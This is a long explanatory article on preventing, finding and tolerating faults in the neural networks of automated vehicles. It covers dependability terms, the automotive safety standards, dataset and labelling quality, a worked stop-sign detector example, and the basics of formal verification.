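# Preventing, finding and tolerating faults in the neural networks of automated vehicles

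## What is a fault in a driving component that was trained and not programmed?

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which a computer system does some or all of the driving. The system steers, brakes and accelerates using data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). These vehicles range from cars with assistance functions, where a person has to keep watching the road, to driverless taxis. Almost all of their driving systems now contain neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples.

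Engineers traditionally make critical software dependable by specifying what it must do, writing code to match and checking the code against the specification. A neural network also has code, but that code contains almost nothing about how to tell a cyclist from a signpost, which the network learns in training. The established methods therefore apply only in part, and it is not obvious what counts as a fault.

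### Where the networks sit and how they get their behaviour

Many driving systems are pipelines. The first stage, perception, turns raw sensor data into a description of the scene, such as the positions of lorries, stop signs and lane edges. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) divides perception into low-level perception, which extracts edges, textures and basic shapes, and high-level perception, which recognises objects and interprets the scene. Prediction then estimates where other road users will be in the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed, and control converts them into steering and braking commands. Developers can use a neural network for any of these stages and ordinary code for the others. In an end-to-end design, they train a single network to turn sensor data directly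 into a path or control commands. Engineers can inspect a pipeline's intermediate results, such as the list of objects, but an end-to-end network might not produce any that a person can read.

A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic steps that use adjustable numbers called weights. A large network has millions or billions of them. To train a sign detector, developers collect images, have people mark the signs in them, and start with more or less random weights. The network processes an image, and a formula called the loss function measures how far the output is from the human marking. This difference is the loss. An algorithm then works out whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would have reduced the loss, and shifts each weight slightly in that direction. After many repetitions, the output mostly matches the markings, and the developers typically freeze the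 weights and install the network in the car. A learned component is a part of the driving system made this way.

Every automated driving function also has an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its developers intend it to drive. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a hands-off function that works only at moderate speeds on divided highways with clear lane markings. The ODD affects what counts as a fault. A detector that cannot recognize signs in snow is no danger in a car that never drives in snow, provided the car can detect snow.

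### The chain from fault to failure

Many methods of safety analysis rely on the terms failure, error and fault from dependability theory, the study of when people can justifiably trust a computing system. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gave these terms their standard definitions. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so identifying one requires someone's judgment. A fault lies dormant until some input activates it, and many errors never become failures, because another part of the system compensates or because nothing uses the wrong value.

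Not everyone uses these terms in this order. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows the standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which an error can be a human action that produces an incorrect result, and a fault is the manifestation of an error in the software. A developer's mistake is then the error, and it comes before the fault. Anyone comparing documents has to check which order each one uses.

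A network that detects traffic signs may have been trained on very few images of rain. In the fault-error-failure sequence of Avižienis and colleagues, the shortage of rainy images is the fault. It does no harm in dry weather. When the car approaches a stop sign in the rain, the input activates the fault and the network returns a list of objects without the stop sign, which is the error. The error may not lead to a failure, since a stored map may mark the sign, the network may detect it a few frames later, or the car may stop anyway because the vehicle in front has stopped. Otherwise, the planner maintains the car's speed and the car drives into the junction. This is the failure, whether or not anyone is hurt.

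The chain of fault, error and failure repeats at each boundary between components in the car. When one component fails, Avižienis and colleagues treat the failure as an external fault for any component that depends on it. The missing sign is therefore a failure of the detector and an external fault for the planner, which may have no fault of its own. An end-to-end network has no such boundary where the error could be caught, so the error remains in the network's internal values until the network outputs a wrong path through the junction.

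Avižienis and colleagues also sort the countermeasures into four means. Fault prevention keeps developers from introducing faults. In the rain example, it would consist of collecting enough wet-weather images. Fault removal finds and corrects faults, mainly through verification. Engineers can verify a system without running it, for instance by mathematical proof, or by running it on selected inputs, which is called testing. Fault tolerance keeps the remaining faults from causing failures, as the stored map does when the detector misses the sign. Fault forecasting estimates how many faults are left and how often they will do damage, partly through tests whose inputs resemble real use. In the example, it would estimate how often the car will meet a stop sign in the rain and how often it will miss one. Avižienis and colleagues recommend using all four means together because people carry out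 each of them imperfectly.

### Where the scheme strains

Defining failure requires some idea of correct service. For ordinary software, that idea is mostly in the specification, but Avižienis and colleagues allow that a specification can itself be wrong, and people may then recognise the failure only by its consequences. They therefore call failures "subjective and disputable". This is the normal case for learned components. Burton (2022) observes in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that the training data take the place of a detailed specification, and that nobody can list the correct output for every input except in trivial applications. For example, "detect a pedestrian in the road" is incomplete as a requirement unless it also states from what distance, with how much of the body hidden behind a parked van, and how many misses in a row are tolerable.

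Burton's answer is to write the safety requirement as a contract. For every possible input i,

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

where A stands for the assumptions about the road and the vehicle, M(i) for the output of the learned component together with any filtering of its results, and G for the guarantees that the output has to meet. The guarantees can leave room for small deviations. For a pedestrian detector Burton proposes that the component must correctly detect each pedestrian within a critical range at a sufficient rate over any sequence of N images, with N left for the engineers to fix. A single missed frame is then an error and need not be a failure.

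Since nobody can prove the contract for all inputs to a realistic system, Burton replaces it with a condition on probability:

P(G holds | A holds) ≥ AC

AC is the acceptance criterion, the lowest tolerable probability that the component keeps its guarantees, and P weights each input by how often it occurs in the ODD. In practice, engineers divide the number of test inputs that satisfy A but violate G by the number that satisfy A, and compare this failure rate with the criterion. This calculation gives every test input equal weight, so it approximates the real rate only if the mix of test inputs resembles the mix on the road.

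An invented example shows how much the failure rate depends on that mix. Suppose a test set holds 10,000 images of stop signs, 9,900 in dry weather and 100 in rain, and the detector misses 10 of the dry signs and 50 of the wet ones. Its measured failure rate is 0.6 per cent, so it passes a 99 per cent target. In a city where a fifth of all encounters with stop signs happen in rain, it would miss about 10 per cent of the signs. Burton adds that engineers can never perfectly know the true distribution of inputs for a task as complex as automated driving, so every such rate is an approximation.

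An engineer also cannot inspect the network and point to the defect. In an ordinary program, the logic lies in the control flow, and a patient engineer can trace a wrong result to a wrong line. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) contrasts this with a neural network, where the logic lies in the weights between neurons and in the activation functions, the formulas that determine each neuron's output. The ability to detect stop signs is spread over a very large number of weights that also serve other purposes. Typically, no single weight is responsible for handling rain, and none is wrong on its own.

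Some faults in learned components can, however, be traced to a specific mistake. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019) catalogues faults that developers ran into, such as the wrong type of network for the task, too few or too many layers, or a mistake in a custom loss function. One developer reported in an interview that changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training, by a factor of ten or a hundred moved accuracy by up to 10 to 15 per cent. These are faults in the old sense, because somebody made a bad choice that can be reversed. They all lie in the process that produced the network.

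*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion about location, placing the faults peculiar to machine learning in the network's structure, the learning algorithm or the training set. It then argues that the resulting failures are not new, because such a fault can only raise the rate of incorrect outputs, and most software already fails by giving an incorrect output for some input. It concludes that existing methods of failure analysis should carry over. This seems right about the form of the failure, but it explains less about the pattern of errors. Burton points out that scattered errors are fairly easy to filter out while consecutive ones are harder to detect, and that a missed object can be harder to catch downstream than a phantom one. Two detectors with the same error rate can therefore pose quite different levels of danger.

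### Fault, or a limit with nothing broken?

A network that meets its accuracy target still makes mistakes, and researchers disagree about whether to call them faults. Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues (2021), in *On Misbehaviour and Fault Tolerance in Machine Learning Systems*, describe such systems as "inherently faulty not by design, but by paradigm". If a model is right 99 per cent of the time, they ask, what should one do about the remaining 1 per cent, and where do those inputs lie? *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization* argues instead that a misclassification does not necessarily imply a bug, because no network can guarantee complete accuracy. Neither position is an experimental result. Myllyaho and colleagues interviewed five software architects, but the remark about the paradigm comes from their opening argument.

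In the case of the car that missed the sign in the rain, what the developers call a fault affects how they respond. Suppose they call the shortage of rainy images a fault. The definitions of Avižienis and colleagues support this, because they count omissions as human-made faults, along with bad decisions taken for economic reasons, which developers often recognise as faults only after a failure. Skipping wet-weather recording to save money fits that description closely. It then makes sense to collect the missing images, retrain the network, and find out which step in the data collection let the gap through. A programmer who corrects a line of ordinary software knows which line changed, but retraining can change every weight. The new network may read signs in rain and do worse at something the old one handled, so the team has to repeat its earlier tests.

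For almost any miss, one can name in hindsight an image that might have prevented it had it been in the training set. If every such missing image is a fault, every dataset has endlessly many, and a developer can neither show that a network is free of faults nor say how many remain. Some misses have nothing to do with missing data. Water on the lens, for example, may have hidden too much of the sign for any network to find it.

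The other option is to say that nothing malfunctioned. The chip computed correctly, the code ran as written, the training worked normally, and the network has a limited ability to recognise signs in rain. Safety engineers call this a functional insufficiency, a limit in what developers specified or trained a component to do that can lead to harm even though nothing is broken. The conditions that expose it, here rain in front of a stop sign, are called triggering conditions. On this view, the network has no defect that developers could repair once and for all. They have to decide what rate of misses they can accept, estimate the actual rate, and then narrow the ODD, add a second source of information or improve the network until the rate is low enough. The weakness of this view is that it can excuse careless work, because developers who never checked their dataset for rain can call the resulting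 misses a known limitation of the technology.

Burton's causal model resolves much of the disagreement by treating the two sides as describing different steps in one causal chain. Causes such as gaps in the training data or an unsuitable network structure produce insufficiencies in the trained model. When a triggering condition exposes an insufficiency, the model gives an erroneous output. A failure follows if later processing does not compensate for that output well enough to prevent an unsafe action. The shortage of rainy images and the poor performance in rain are successive steps, so one can call the first a fault and the second an insufficiency without contradiction. The dispute remains only where nobody can find an earlier cause, or where the only cause anyone can name is that the developers did not anticipate everything.

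Separating the links also shows which countermeasures are available. For misclassifications that stem from an incomplete description of the task, Burton's worked analysis of a pedestrian detector lists only a remedy during development, a better balanced training set. For false alarms that arise because the world has changed since training, it lists only a check during driving for inputs unlike the training data. Myllyaho and colleagues also argue that a dependable system needs fault tolerance as well as prevention, because preventing faults in a learned component amounts to building a more accurate model, which works only up to a point.

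### Which standard covers which cause

The car industry addresses malfunction and insufficiency in separate International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standards. ISO 26262, on functional safety, covers dangers from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, which come from random hardware faults or from systematic faults in the design of hardware and software. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers dangers from functional insufficiencies and reasonably foreseeable misuse. A missed stop sign can fall under either standard. It falls under ISO 26262 if a flipped memory cell corrupted the image or a programming mistake cropped the edge of every frame, and under ISO 21448 if the hardware and code worked but the network was poor at recognizing signs in rain.

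Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at the chip maker Qualcomm, analyze the hands-off highway function under both ISO 26262 and SOTIF and reach different results. ISO 26262 grades each danger by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. The grades run from ASIL A up to ASIL D, with a class called quality management (QM) for risks too low to need an ASIL. They rate unintended activation as QM because the driver remains responsible for the car. Their SOTIF analysis, however, identifies a hazard. The perception system may wrongly classify the road as within the ODD, so the function engages and the driver lets go of the wheel just when the car needs steering. They rate the possible harm as a severe injury that the victim would probably survive. The example uses no data from the road, and they assume that the remaining risk exceeds the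 acceptable level. It still shows how a company that stopped at the ISO 26262 grade could give a dangerous learned component little scrutiny.

According to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks, and the fullest guidance comes from a newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). A PAS, or Publicly Available Specification, ranks below a full international standard. The stated scope of ISO/PAS 8800 covers three sources of unsafe behaviour in a vehicle's AI elements: output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. It adapts the relevant clauses of ISO 26262 for malfunctions, extends ISO 21448 for insufficiencies, and adds a model of what causes those insufficiencies. It also has a long chapter on datasets.

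Not every learned component needs all three documents. ISO 21448 applies where safety depends on perceiving the surroundings correctly. It covers sign detectors but not, in ISO's own example, an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a network that estimates the charge left in a battery, therefore uses only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800.

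ISO/PAS 8800 has limits that matter for automated driving. It focuses on machine learning in general and does not go into the details of deep neural networks. Because the uses of AI vary so widely and the technology changes so fast, it offers principles for building a safety argument and sets no detailed requirements for the product. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) raises the more serious objection that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the individual learned component. The paper argues that existing standards do not make this translation possible for Level 3 systems, which drive by themselves in limited conditions and hand control back to a person on request. The three documents together do not specify, for example, how many stop signs a detector may miss before the car as a whole is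 too dangerous.

ISO has marked the 2024 edition for revision but had not published a successor by early December 2026. On 7 October 2026 it added two parts of a planned full standard to its work programme: *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026), on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026), on general requirements for any AI technology. Later parts can refine these for particular methods such as machine learning. The draft scope no longer lists insufficiencies, systematic errors and hardware errors separately and refers only to risk from "AI errors", a term that Part 1 will presumably have to define. A companion report, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026), has been in preparation since June.

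## How far can faults be prevented in the specification, the data and the training?

In ordinary software, fault prevention is mostly about how people write code. The developers of a learned component make their most important decisions when they define the network's task, collect and label images, and choose the type of network and the training method. Best practice covers all of these decisions and includes recording them. It also includes checking the tools, because a bug in a labelling program can spoil a whole dataset unnoticed. Few people doubt that such care reduces faults, but there is little measurement of how much.

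### What carried over from ordinary software

Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software, lists 83 methods, from naming conventions to fault injection. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) assessed whether each of its requirements still made sense for a component trained on labelled examples. Their assessment is partly out of date because it used the 2011 edition and left out end-to-end networks, but the two obstacles they identified remain, namely that the specification is incomplete and that people cannot interpret the network.

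Salay and Czarnecki estimated the effect of each obstacle separately. They gave a method two points if the standard highly recommends it and one if it merely recommends it, then calculated the share of points belonging to methods that would still work, averaged over the four ASIL grades. Without a specification but with a readable implementation, the share is about half for both verification and testing. With a specification but an unreadable network, it is 97 per cent for testing and only 26 per cent for verification. They give no figure for a component with both problems, which is the usual case in a car. The scores also don't measure how many faults each method catches, and some surely catch more than others.

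| Methods in ISO 26262 Part 6 | Use for a learned component, after Salay and Czarnecki |
|---|---|
| Coding guidelines and rules on program structure, such as limits on pointers and recursion | Mostly none |
| Detecting and handling errors while the system runs | Carry over, though some checks need at least a partial specification |
| Deriving test cases from requirements and boundary values | Carry over as far as the partial specification reaches |
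| Unit tests | Mostly carry over |
| Measures of how much of the code the tests have exercised | Need substitutes designed for networks |
| Walk-throughs and inspections | Work only if people can interpret the network |

To fill the gaps, Salay and Czarnecki proposed that developers use machine learning only for tasks they cannot specify completely. Under this rule, developers would use ordinary code and suitable sensors to detect any obstacle within ten metres, and machine learning to tell pedestrians from other obstacles. For tasks that need machine learning, Salay and Czarnecki proposed that developers write the strongest partial specification they can (for example, that a pedestrian is less than eight feet tall) and add a separate specification for the dataset.

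ISO/PAS 8800 later made the dataset specification part of official guidance. According to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), a dataset has its own lifecycle of requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. The development team derives the requirements from nine properties: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. It also has to analyse the dataset for gaps that could lead to the violation of a safety requirement.

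### From missed signs to a score of 0.90

The British Standards Institution (BSI) published a worked example of this process in January 2025. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) takes a stop-sign detector through one pass of the lifecycle. The detector is an illustration, not a product, which makes it easy to see where the steps work and where they fall short.

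Hawkins starts with the vehicle. A safety analysis sets how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, though the example leaves the number out. Dividing by the number of signs the car will meet gives a tolerable probability of missing any one sign. The engineers then consider the camera's frame rate, the number of detections the car needs before it acts, its top speed and its braking distance on a bad road, and arrive at three safety requirements for the learned component:

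- SR1: it detects a stop sign on the planned path, in the correct location, in 95 per cent of the frames where the sign is within 80 metres.
- SR2: where there is no stop sign, it reports one in at most 1 per cent of frames. (The original wording is ambiguous, but this is the natural reading.)
- SR3: it places the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

A car at 50 km/h covers 80 metres in just under six seconds, so a camera taking ten pictures a second would photograph the sign almost 60 times. If the misses were independent of one another, SR1 would be very reassuring, because the probability of missing the sign in every frame of a given run of ten would be 0.05 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 10 trillion.

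But successive frames show the same sign in the same light behind the same branch, so whatever hides it in one frame probably hides it in the next. Suppose the detector finds 95 per cent of signs in every frame and never finds the other 5 per cent, which are faded or overgrown. It meets SR1 exactly, yet the car drives past one stop sign in twenty. The result can be worse if the car loses track of a sign after a gap of ten frames. With 60 frames per sign, SR1 permits an average of three misses per sign, and those misses could all fall into ten-frame gaps at 30 per cent of the signs. The per-frame figure therefore sets no useful limit on the chance of missing a sign.

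Detectors frequently miss objects in consecutive frames, according to *PerceMon* (2021), which presents a tool for monitoring perception systems. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the car's software stops tracking a stationary vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash.

*The missing link* (2021) offers a partial solution, which is to bound the probability of a dangerous sequence separately for each cause. If raindrops disturb the detector, it may be fair to treat the errors in successive frames as independent, given that it is raining. This works only if the named cause accounts for everything the frames have in common. If the sign is also faded, the errors can still be correlated. A simpler remedy would be to write the requirement per sign, as the share of signs that the car detects early enough to stop. Hawkins's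 analysis starts with that share but loses it in the conversion to frames.

The next step merges the three requirements into one. Hawkins requires a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90 for stop signs. To calculate average precision, engineers sort the detector's reports by confidence and plot precision, the share of reports that are right, against recall, the share of real signs found. The area under the curve is the score, and mAP averages it over object classes or over several definitions of a correct report. A report counts as correct if its box overlaps the human-drawn box well enough, measured by intersection over union:

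IoU = area shared by the two boxes / total area the two boxes cover

A single score makes it easy to compare candidate networks, but it cannot replace SR1, SR2 and SR3. A detector that finds 90 per cent of the signs, never finds the rest and raises no false alarms has an average precision of 0.90, so it passes, although SR1 requires 95 per cent. A detector that finds every sign, but with one false report in ten at every level of confidence, also scores 0.90. In a test set with as many empty frames as frames with a sign, it could raise a false alarm in about 11 per cent of the empty frames, far above the 1 per cent in SR2.

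A detector's box can also pass the usual IoU test and still give too inaccurate a position. A stop sign 75 centimetres wide and 80 metres away might appear about 9.4 pixels across in a camera image. If the detector draws the box one pixel too wide and one pixel too tall, the IoU is still about 0.82, well above the common pass mark of 0.5. But software that judged distance from the size of the box would place the sign almost 8 metres too close, when the limit for that error is 1.2 metres.

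Hawkins recognises that someone has to justify the threshold, and proposes to calculate distances from the images and show that an overlap too poor for the mAP requirement also breaks the distance limit. Safety requires the converse, that every position error above 1.2 metres also fails the overlap test. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) avoids the problem for pedestrians by defining a safe detection as one whose box fully contains the labelled box. A box a quarter too wide and a box a fifth too narrow can both have an IoU of 0.8, but only the wide one covers the whole person. For the stop sign, the obvious course is to keep three pass marks and use mAP only to rank the candidates.

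### Data for the sign detector

Hawkins adds a robustness requirement that the 0.90 must hold across ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. The team then translates both into requirements on the data.

| Criterion | Requirement | How the example meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images represent those from the vehicle's own camera | A different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution |
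| Relevance | All signs are ones found on UK roads | Images from Germany, minus signs that do not apply in the UK |
| Accuracy | Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Trained labellers and random checks |
| Balance | Equal numbers of images for every sign in the UK regulations | Rare wildlife warnings merged into one class, surplus speed signs dropped |
| Completeness | Images for each viable combination of conditions | Synthetic images added where heavy rain was scarce |

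The completeness requirement addresses the shortage of rainy images, and a team that followed it would notice the gap before the car encountered a stop sign in the rain. But the requirement is very hard to satisfy. Hawkins's simplified list has six conditions, far fewer than any real operational design domain. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each and the other conditions have three each, which makes 1,728 combinations. The dataset has about 52,000 images in 43 classes. Including one image of each class under every combination would take more than 74,000, although some combinations, such as certain kinds of glare in the dark, may not be possible.

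Synthetic images are the practical solution. The example uses simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for rain and glare, and it creates parts of the verification data with image augmentation. Hawkins sensibly has different people build the verification dataset, but they can still use the same generator as the people who build the training data. A detector trained and checked on artificial rain from the same source may have learned patterns specific to that generator, and the check might not reveal this.

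ISO/PAS 8800 covers this kind of problem under independence. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a cruder and common violation, in which a team splits the frames of one video between the training set and the test set. The network is then tested on images almost identical to those it was trained on, so it can score well by memorizing them. They cite work on networks that draw road maps from sensor data, where two popular datasets had the same places in both the training and test sets. Performance dropped significantly when researchers separated the places.

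Hawkins's example may have this flaw. The team sets aside 20 per cent of the images in each class for internal testing. The dataset has the same number of images and classes as a public benchmark of German signs, whose training images come in runs of 30 showing the same physical sign. If that is the dataset and the team drew the 20 per cent at random, nearly every sign in the internal test would also be in the training data. The benchmark's images are cropped closely around one sign, so they could not be used to test whether a detector finds a distant stop sign in a busy street.

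### How good are the labels?

A network learns whatever the labellers marked, including their mistakes. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes, and sorts the recurring problems into 18 types. Some are slips, such as labelling a van as a truck, but many come from how companies divide the work. Labellers may not know what the data are for, guidelines may leave unclear whether someone on a scooter counts as a pedestrian, and one expert complained that without a feedback loop between teams "mistakes get repeated". The interviews don't establish how often these problems occur, and the study excludes any that came up three times or fewer.

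*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees et al., 2026) measured how often public datasets leave visible objects unlabelled. Crowdworkers relabelled four datasets, two of them from driving, with at least 11 people judging the class of each object. Experts then reviewed samples of the images for objects that were still unlabelled. In Cityscapes, a set of urban street scenes, the original labels lacked 11.1 per cent of the visible objects, and the new ones lacked 3.8 per cent. In KITTI, an older driving dataset, the figures were 41.5 and 11.6 per cent.

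The KITTI figure sounds worse than it is because it includes objects in regions that the dataset's makers deliberately marked "don't care". Among objects at least 40 pixels high whose class the labellers largely agreed on, missing labels amount to 2.4 per cent of the original number, and badly placed boxes are more common at 5.5 per cent. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, looked only at KITTI's pedestrians and found at least 18 per cent of the annotations missing or inaccurate. These are research datasets, and a carmaker's own may be better or worse.

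A network trained on data with missing labels can learn to treat some real objects as background. Missing labels also distort testing, because a pedestrian who is unlabelled in the test data isn't counted as missed when the network fails to detect them. If a test set lacks labels for 11 per cent of its objects, as Cityscapes did, and a detector finds 95 per cent of the labelled ones, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 84 to 96 per cent, depending on how many of the unlabelled objects it finds. A test with labels of this quality is not precise enough to check a requirement such as SR1.

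When Penquitt and colleagues switched to the new labels on KITTI, the average precision of a detector from the YOLO family, the type Hawkins uses, fell from 74.7 to 26.7 points. On Cityscapes, the score of a detector of the same type rose from 38.1 to 44.4. The ranking of detectors also changed on KITTI, where Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, went from far behind the YOLO model to well ahead of it, although Penquitt and colleagues describe the ranking as largely stable. Part of the change in scores reflects different rules about what to label, but a team that chose its network by the original scores would still have chosen differently under the new ones.

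Software can help find bad labels, but not very reliably. The best method that Penquitt and colleagues tested on Cityscapes ranks suspicious objects by the confidence of a separate detector. At its best setting it found 44 per cent of the label errors, and 72 per cent of its alarms were false. Tools that had performed well on artificially inserted errors did worse. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* also reports that a careless round of corrections can introduce more errors than it removes.

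Many companies now use another network to draft the labels and have people check them. This saves labour, but Abbaspour and colleagues point out that checking is slow because the errors are hard to predict. The labelling tool may also introduce systematic faults, and ISO/PAS 8800 explicitly excludes guidelines for tools that use AI.

### Choosing and training the network

Hawkins's team starts with a network previously used in an autonomous truck and continues its training on the sign images, which takes less time than starting from random weights. To help the network cope with new scenes, the team blends pairs of training images together with their labels (image mix-up) and uses a scheduler to change the learning rate during training. The team trains many candidates, discards those that miss the mAP or robustness requirement, and picks a Pareto-optimal one from the rest, meaning that no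 other candidate has both fewer misses and fewer false alarms. Several candidates can be Pareto-optimal, so somebody still has to decide how many extra false alarms to accept to avoid missing a stop sign. The team records the choice and the reasons in a development log.

Data augmentation trains the network on altered copies of its images. Salay and Czarnecki express the aim as an invariance. If F is the network and g a change that should not matter, such as adding snow, then for every image I

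F(g(I)) = F(I)

Training on snowy copies makes this more likely for images like those in the training set but does not guarantee it for any of them. Robust training goes further by searching at each step for the small change to the image that most increases the loss, then adjusting the weights using the altered image. The search runs the network several times per step, so training takes much longer, and the resulting network is usually somewhat less accurate on unaltered images. It is also robust mainly to the kind of change used in training.

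There is little evidence of how much augmentation improves driving systems. *Development Methodologies for Safety Critical Machine Learning Applications in the Automotive Domain*, by Rabe, Milz and Mäder, surveys 52 publications up to 2020. Of the nine that dealt with data, three included a quantitative evaluation, and methods for altering images were often a by-product whose effect nobody measured separately. Hawkins's example does not compare the detector with and without the artificial rain either. More recently, Penquitt and colleagues trained detectors on labels that record how far the labellers disagreed. In preliminary experiments, this slightly improved the match between the networks' confidence and human judgment.

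For the final check, Hawkins picks fog, which is especially hard for the car's camera, and sets the goal that the detector should spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The check uses DeepCert, a method that Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, developed to find out how much haze, blur or contrast change a network can stand. For haze, it replaces each pixel x with

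x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

where C is the colour of the haze and ε runs from 0, a clear image, to 1, a blank one. Hawkins reports that the selected network, "Model 3b", keeps its mAP of 0.9 up to an ε of 0.5.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The formula spreads haze evenly over the picture, whereas real fog hides distant signs more than near ones, so an ε of 0.5 does not correspond to any particular visibility in metres. The example also includes no measurement of human drivers. The network's name suggests that Hawkins's curve comes from Paterson and colleagues' experiments, where Model 3B sorts small cropped images into seven speed-limit signs, with no stop sign among them, and the haze curve shows classification accuracy, not mAP. If so, the curve belongs to a different network doing a different task. The formal proofs in those experiments covered only two simpler networks and 30 images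 of signs.

DeepCert is more useful for comparing candidates. Model 3A was slightly more accurate than 3B on clear images (98.8 against 98.4 per cent) and better through most of the haze range, but 3B did better in thick haze and when the contrast changed. Robustness to one disturbance evidently does not carry over to another. At an ε of 1, where the sign is no longer visible, both networks assigned the blank image to the same speed-limit class because neither had an output for "no sign".

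### Mistakes that teams already know about

Teams can consult the catalogue in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* for ordinary mistakes in building and training a network. The catalogue is based on 1,059 forum posts and bug reports and on interviews with 20 developers, and another 21 developers checked it. It lists 92 types of fault in five main groups, according to *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024), which used the catalogue to classify the repairs in collections of faulty programs.

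A team can use the list as a checklist in reviews. The experts whom Saeeda and colleagues consulted saw the same use for the study's list of 18 labelling problems, and compared it to the tables of failure modes that car engineers already keep. Neither catalogue gives the frequency of faults in finished cars. Developers post on forums about problems they have noticed, typically because a program crashed or a network failed to learn. When a network trains smoothly on too few rainy images, they see no problem to report.

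### Why a good process gives no failure rate

According to Salay and Czarnecki, ISO 26262 rests on the principle that if developers work with enough rigour, the remaining risk from software falls to an acceptable level. The ASIL grade determines how much rigour they need, and the focus is on that rigour rather than on measuring an error rate. For ordinary software, the industry can at least cite long experience with the methods. For machine learning, Salay and Czarnecki judged in 2018 that most best practices had yet to reach consensus, and nobody has since shown that a given set of dataset reviews and labelling checks leads to a given rate of missed signs.

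The same process can also produce networks that fail at different rates. Hawkins's team trains many distinct candidates and picks one partly by its score on the internal test. That score is likely to overstate the chosen network's performance, because some of its lead is luck. The separate verification dataset corrects for this the first time the team uses it. But Hawkins expects the team to revise the design when verification finds problems, and each revision fits the network a little more closely to that dataset unless someone collects new images.

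Verification yields a failure rate, but like any measured failure rate, it depends on the mix of test images. Hawkins adds extreme conditions and awkward combinations, such as fog with a half-hidden sign in poor light, which helps to expose weaknesses but makes the mix less like what the car meets on the road. To convert the result back into missed signs per 1,000 miles, the team would have to know how often the car meets each condition, count whole approaches to a sign instead of frames, and allow for errors in the labels. The example doesn't supply the figures needed for this, and a team could complete every step in it without learning them.

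## What can be proved about a neural network that helps to drive a car?

Even after following a good process, developers don't know how the finished network will respond to an image that nobody has collected. Formal verification can settle this for some sets of images, because a proof covers every image in the set. Engineers already use such proofs for other critical software. Zhang and Li (2019) note in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends formal methods for systems that need high integrity. But the standard does not recommend AI techniques for those systems, so it doesn't help with verifying a neural network.

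A verification problem consists of a network f, a set X of inputs and a property P that the output should have. The aim is to prove that

for every x in X, f(x) satisfies P

*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) states the problem this way for networks that control a vehicle from camera images. For a stop-sign detector, X might be all images that differ from one photograph by at most two brightness levels in each pixel, and P might be that the output still contains a stop sign. An input in X whose output violates P is a counterexample, and finding one proves that P does not hold for all of X.

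A verification method is sound if it never claims to have proved a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. A method that answers "unknown" to everything is sound but useless, so in practice it also matters how often a sound method finds a proof or a counterexample in the time available.

### A small proof by hand

Many networks are built from ReLUs (rectified linear units), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. Here is a network with one input and two ReLUs:

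y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1

Suppose that safety requires y ≥ −0.5. Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, calculates a lower and an upper bound at each step. Since x + 1 lies between 0 and 2, so does the output of the first ReLU. The output of the second lies between 0 and 1. The lower bound on y is therefore 0 − 1 = −1, and the upper bound is 2 − 0 = 2. This range includes values below −0.5, so the method does not prove safety. It does not provide a counterexample either, because y could reach −1 only if x were −1 in the first ReLU and 1 in the second. Interval arithmetic does not account for both ReLUs using the same x.

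One remedy is to split the problem at x = 0:

- For x from −1 to 0, the first ReLU lies between 0 and 1 and the second is 0, so y lies between 0 and 1.
- For x from 0 to 1, the first ReLU lies between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2.

In both halves y is at least 0, which proves the property.

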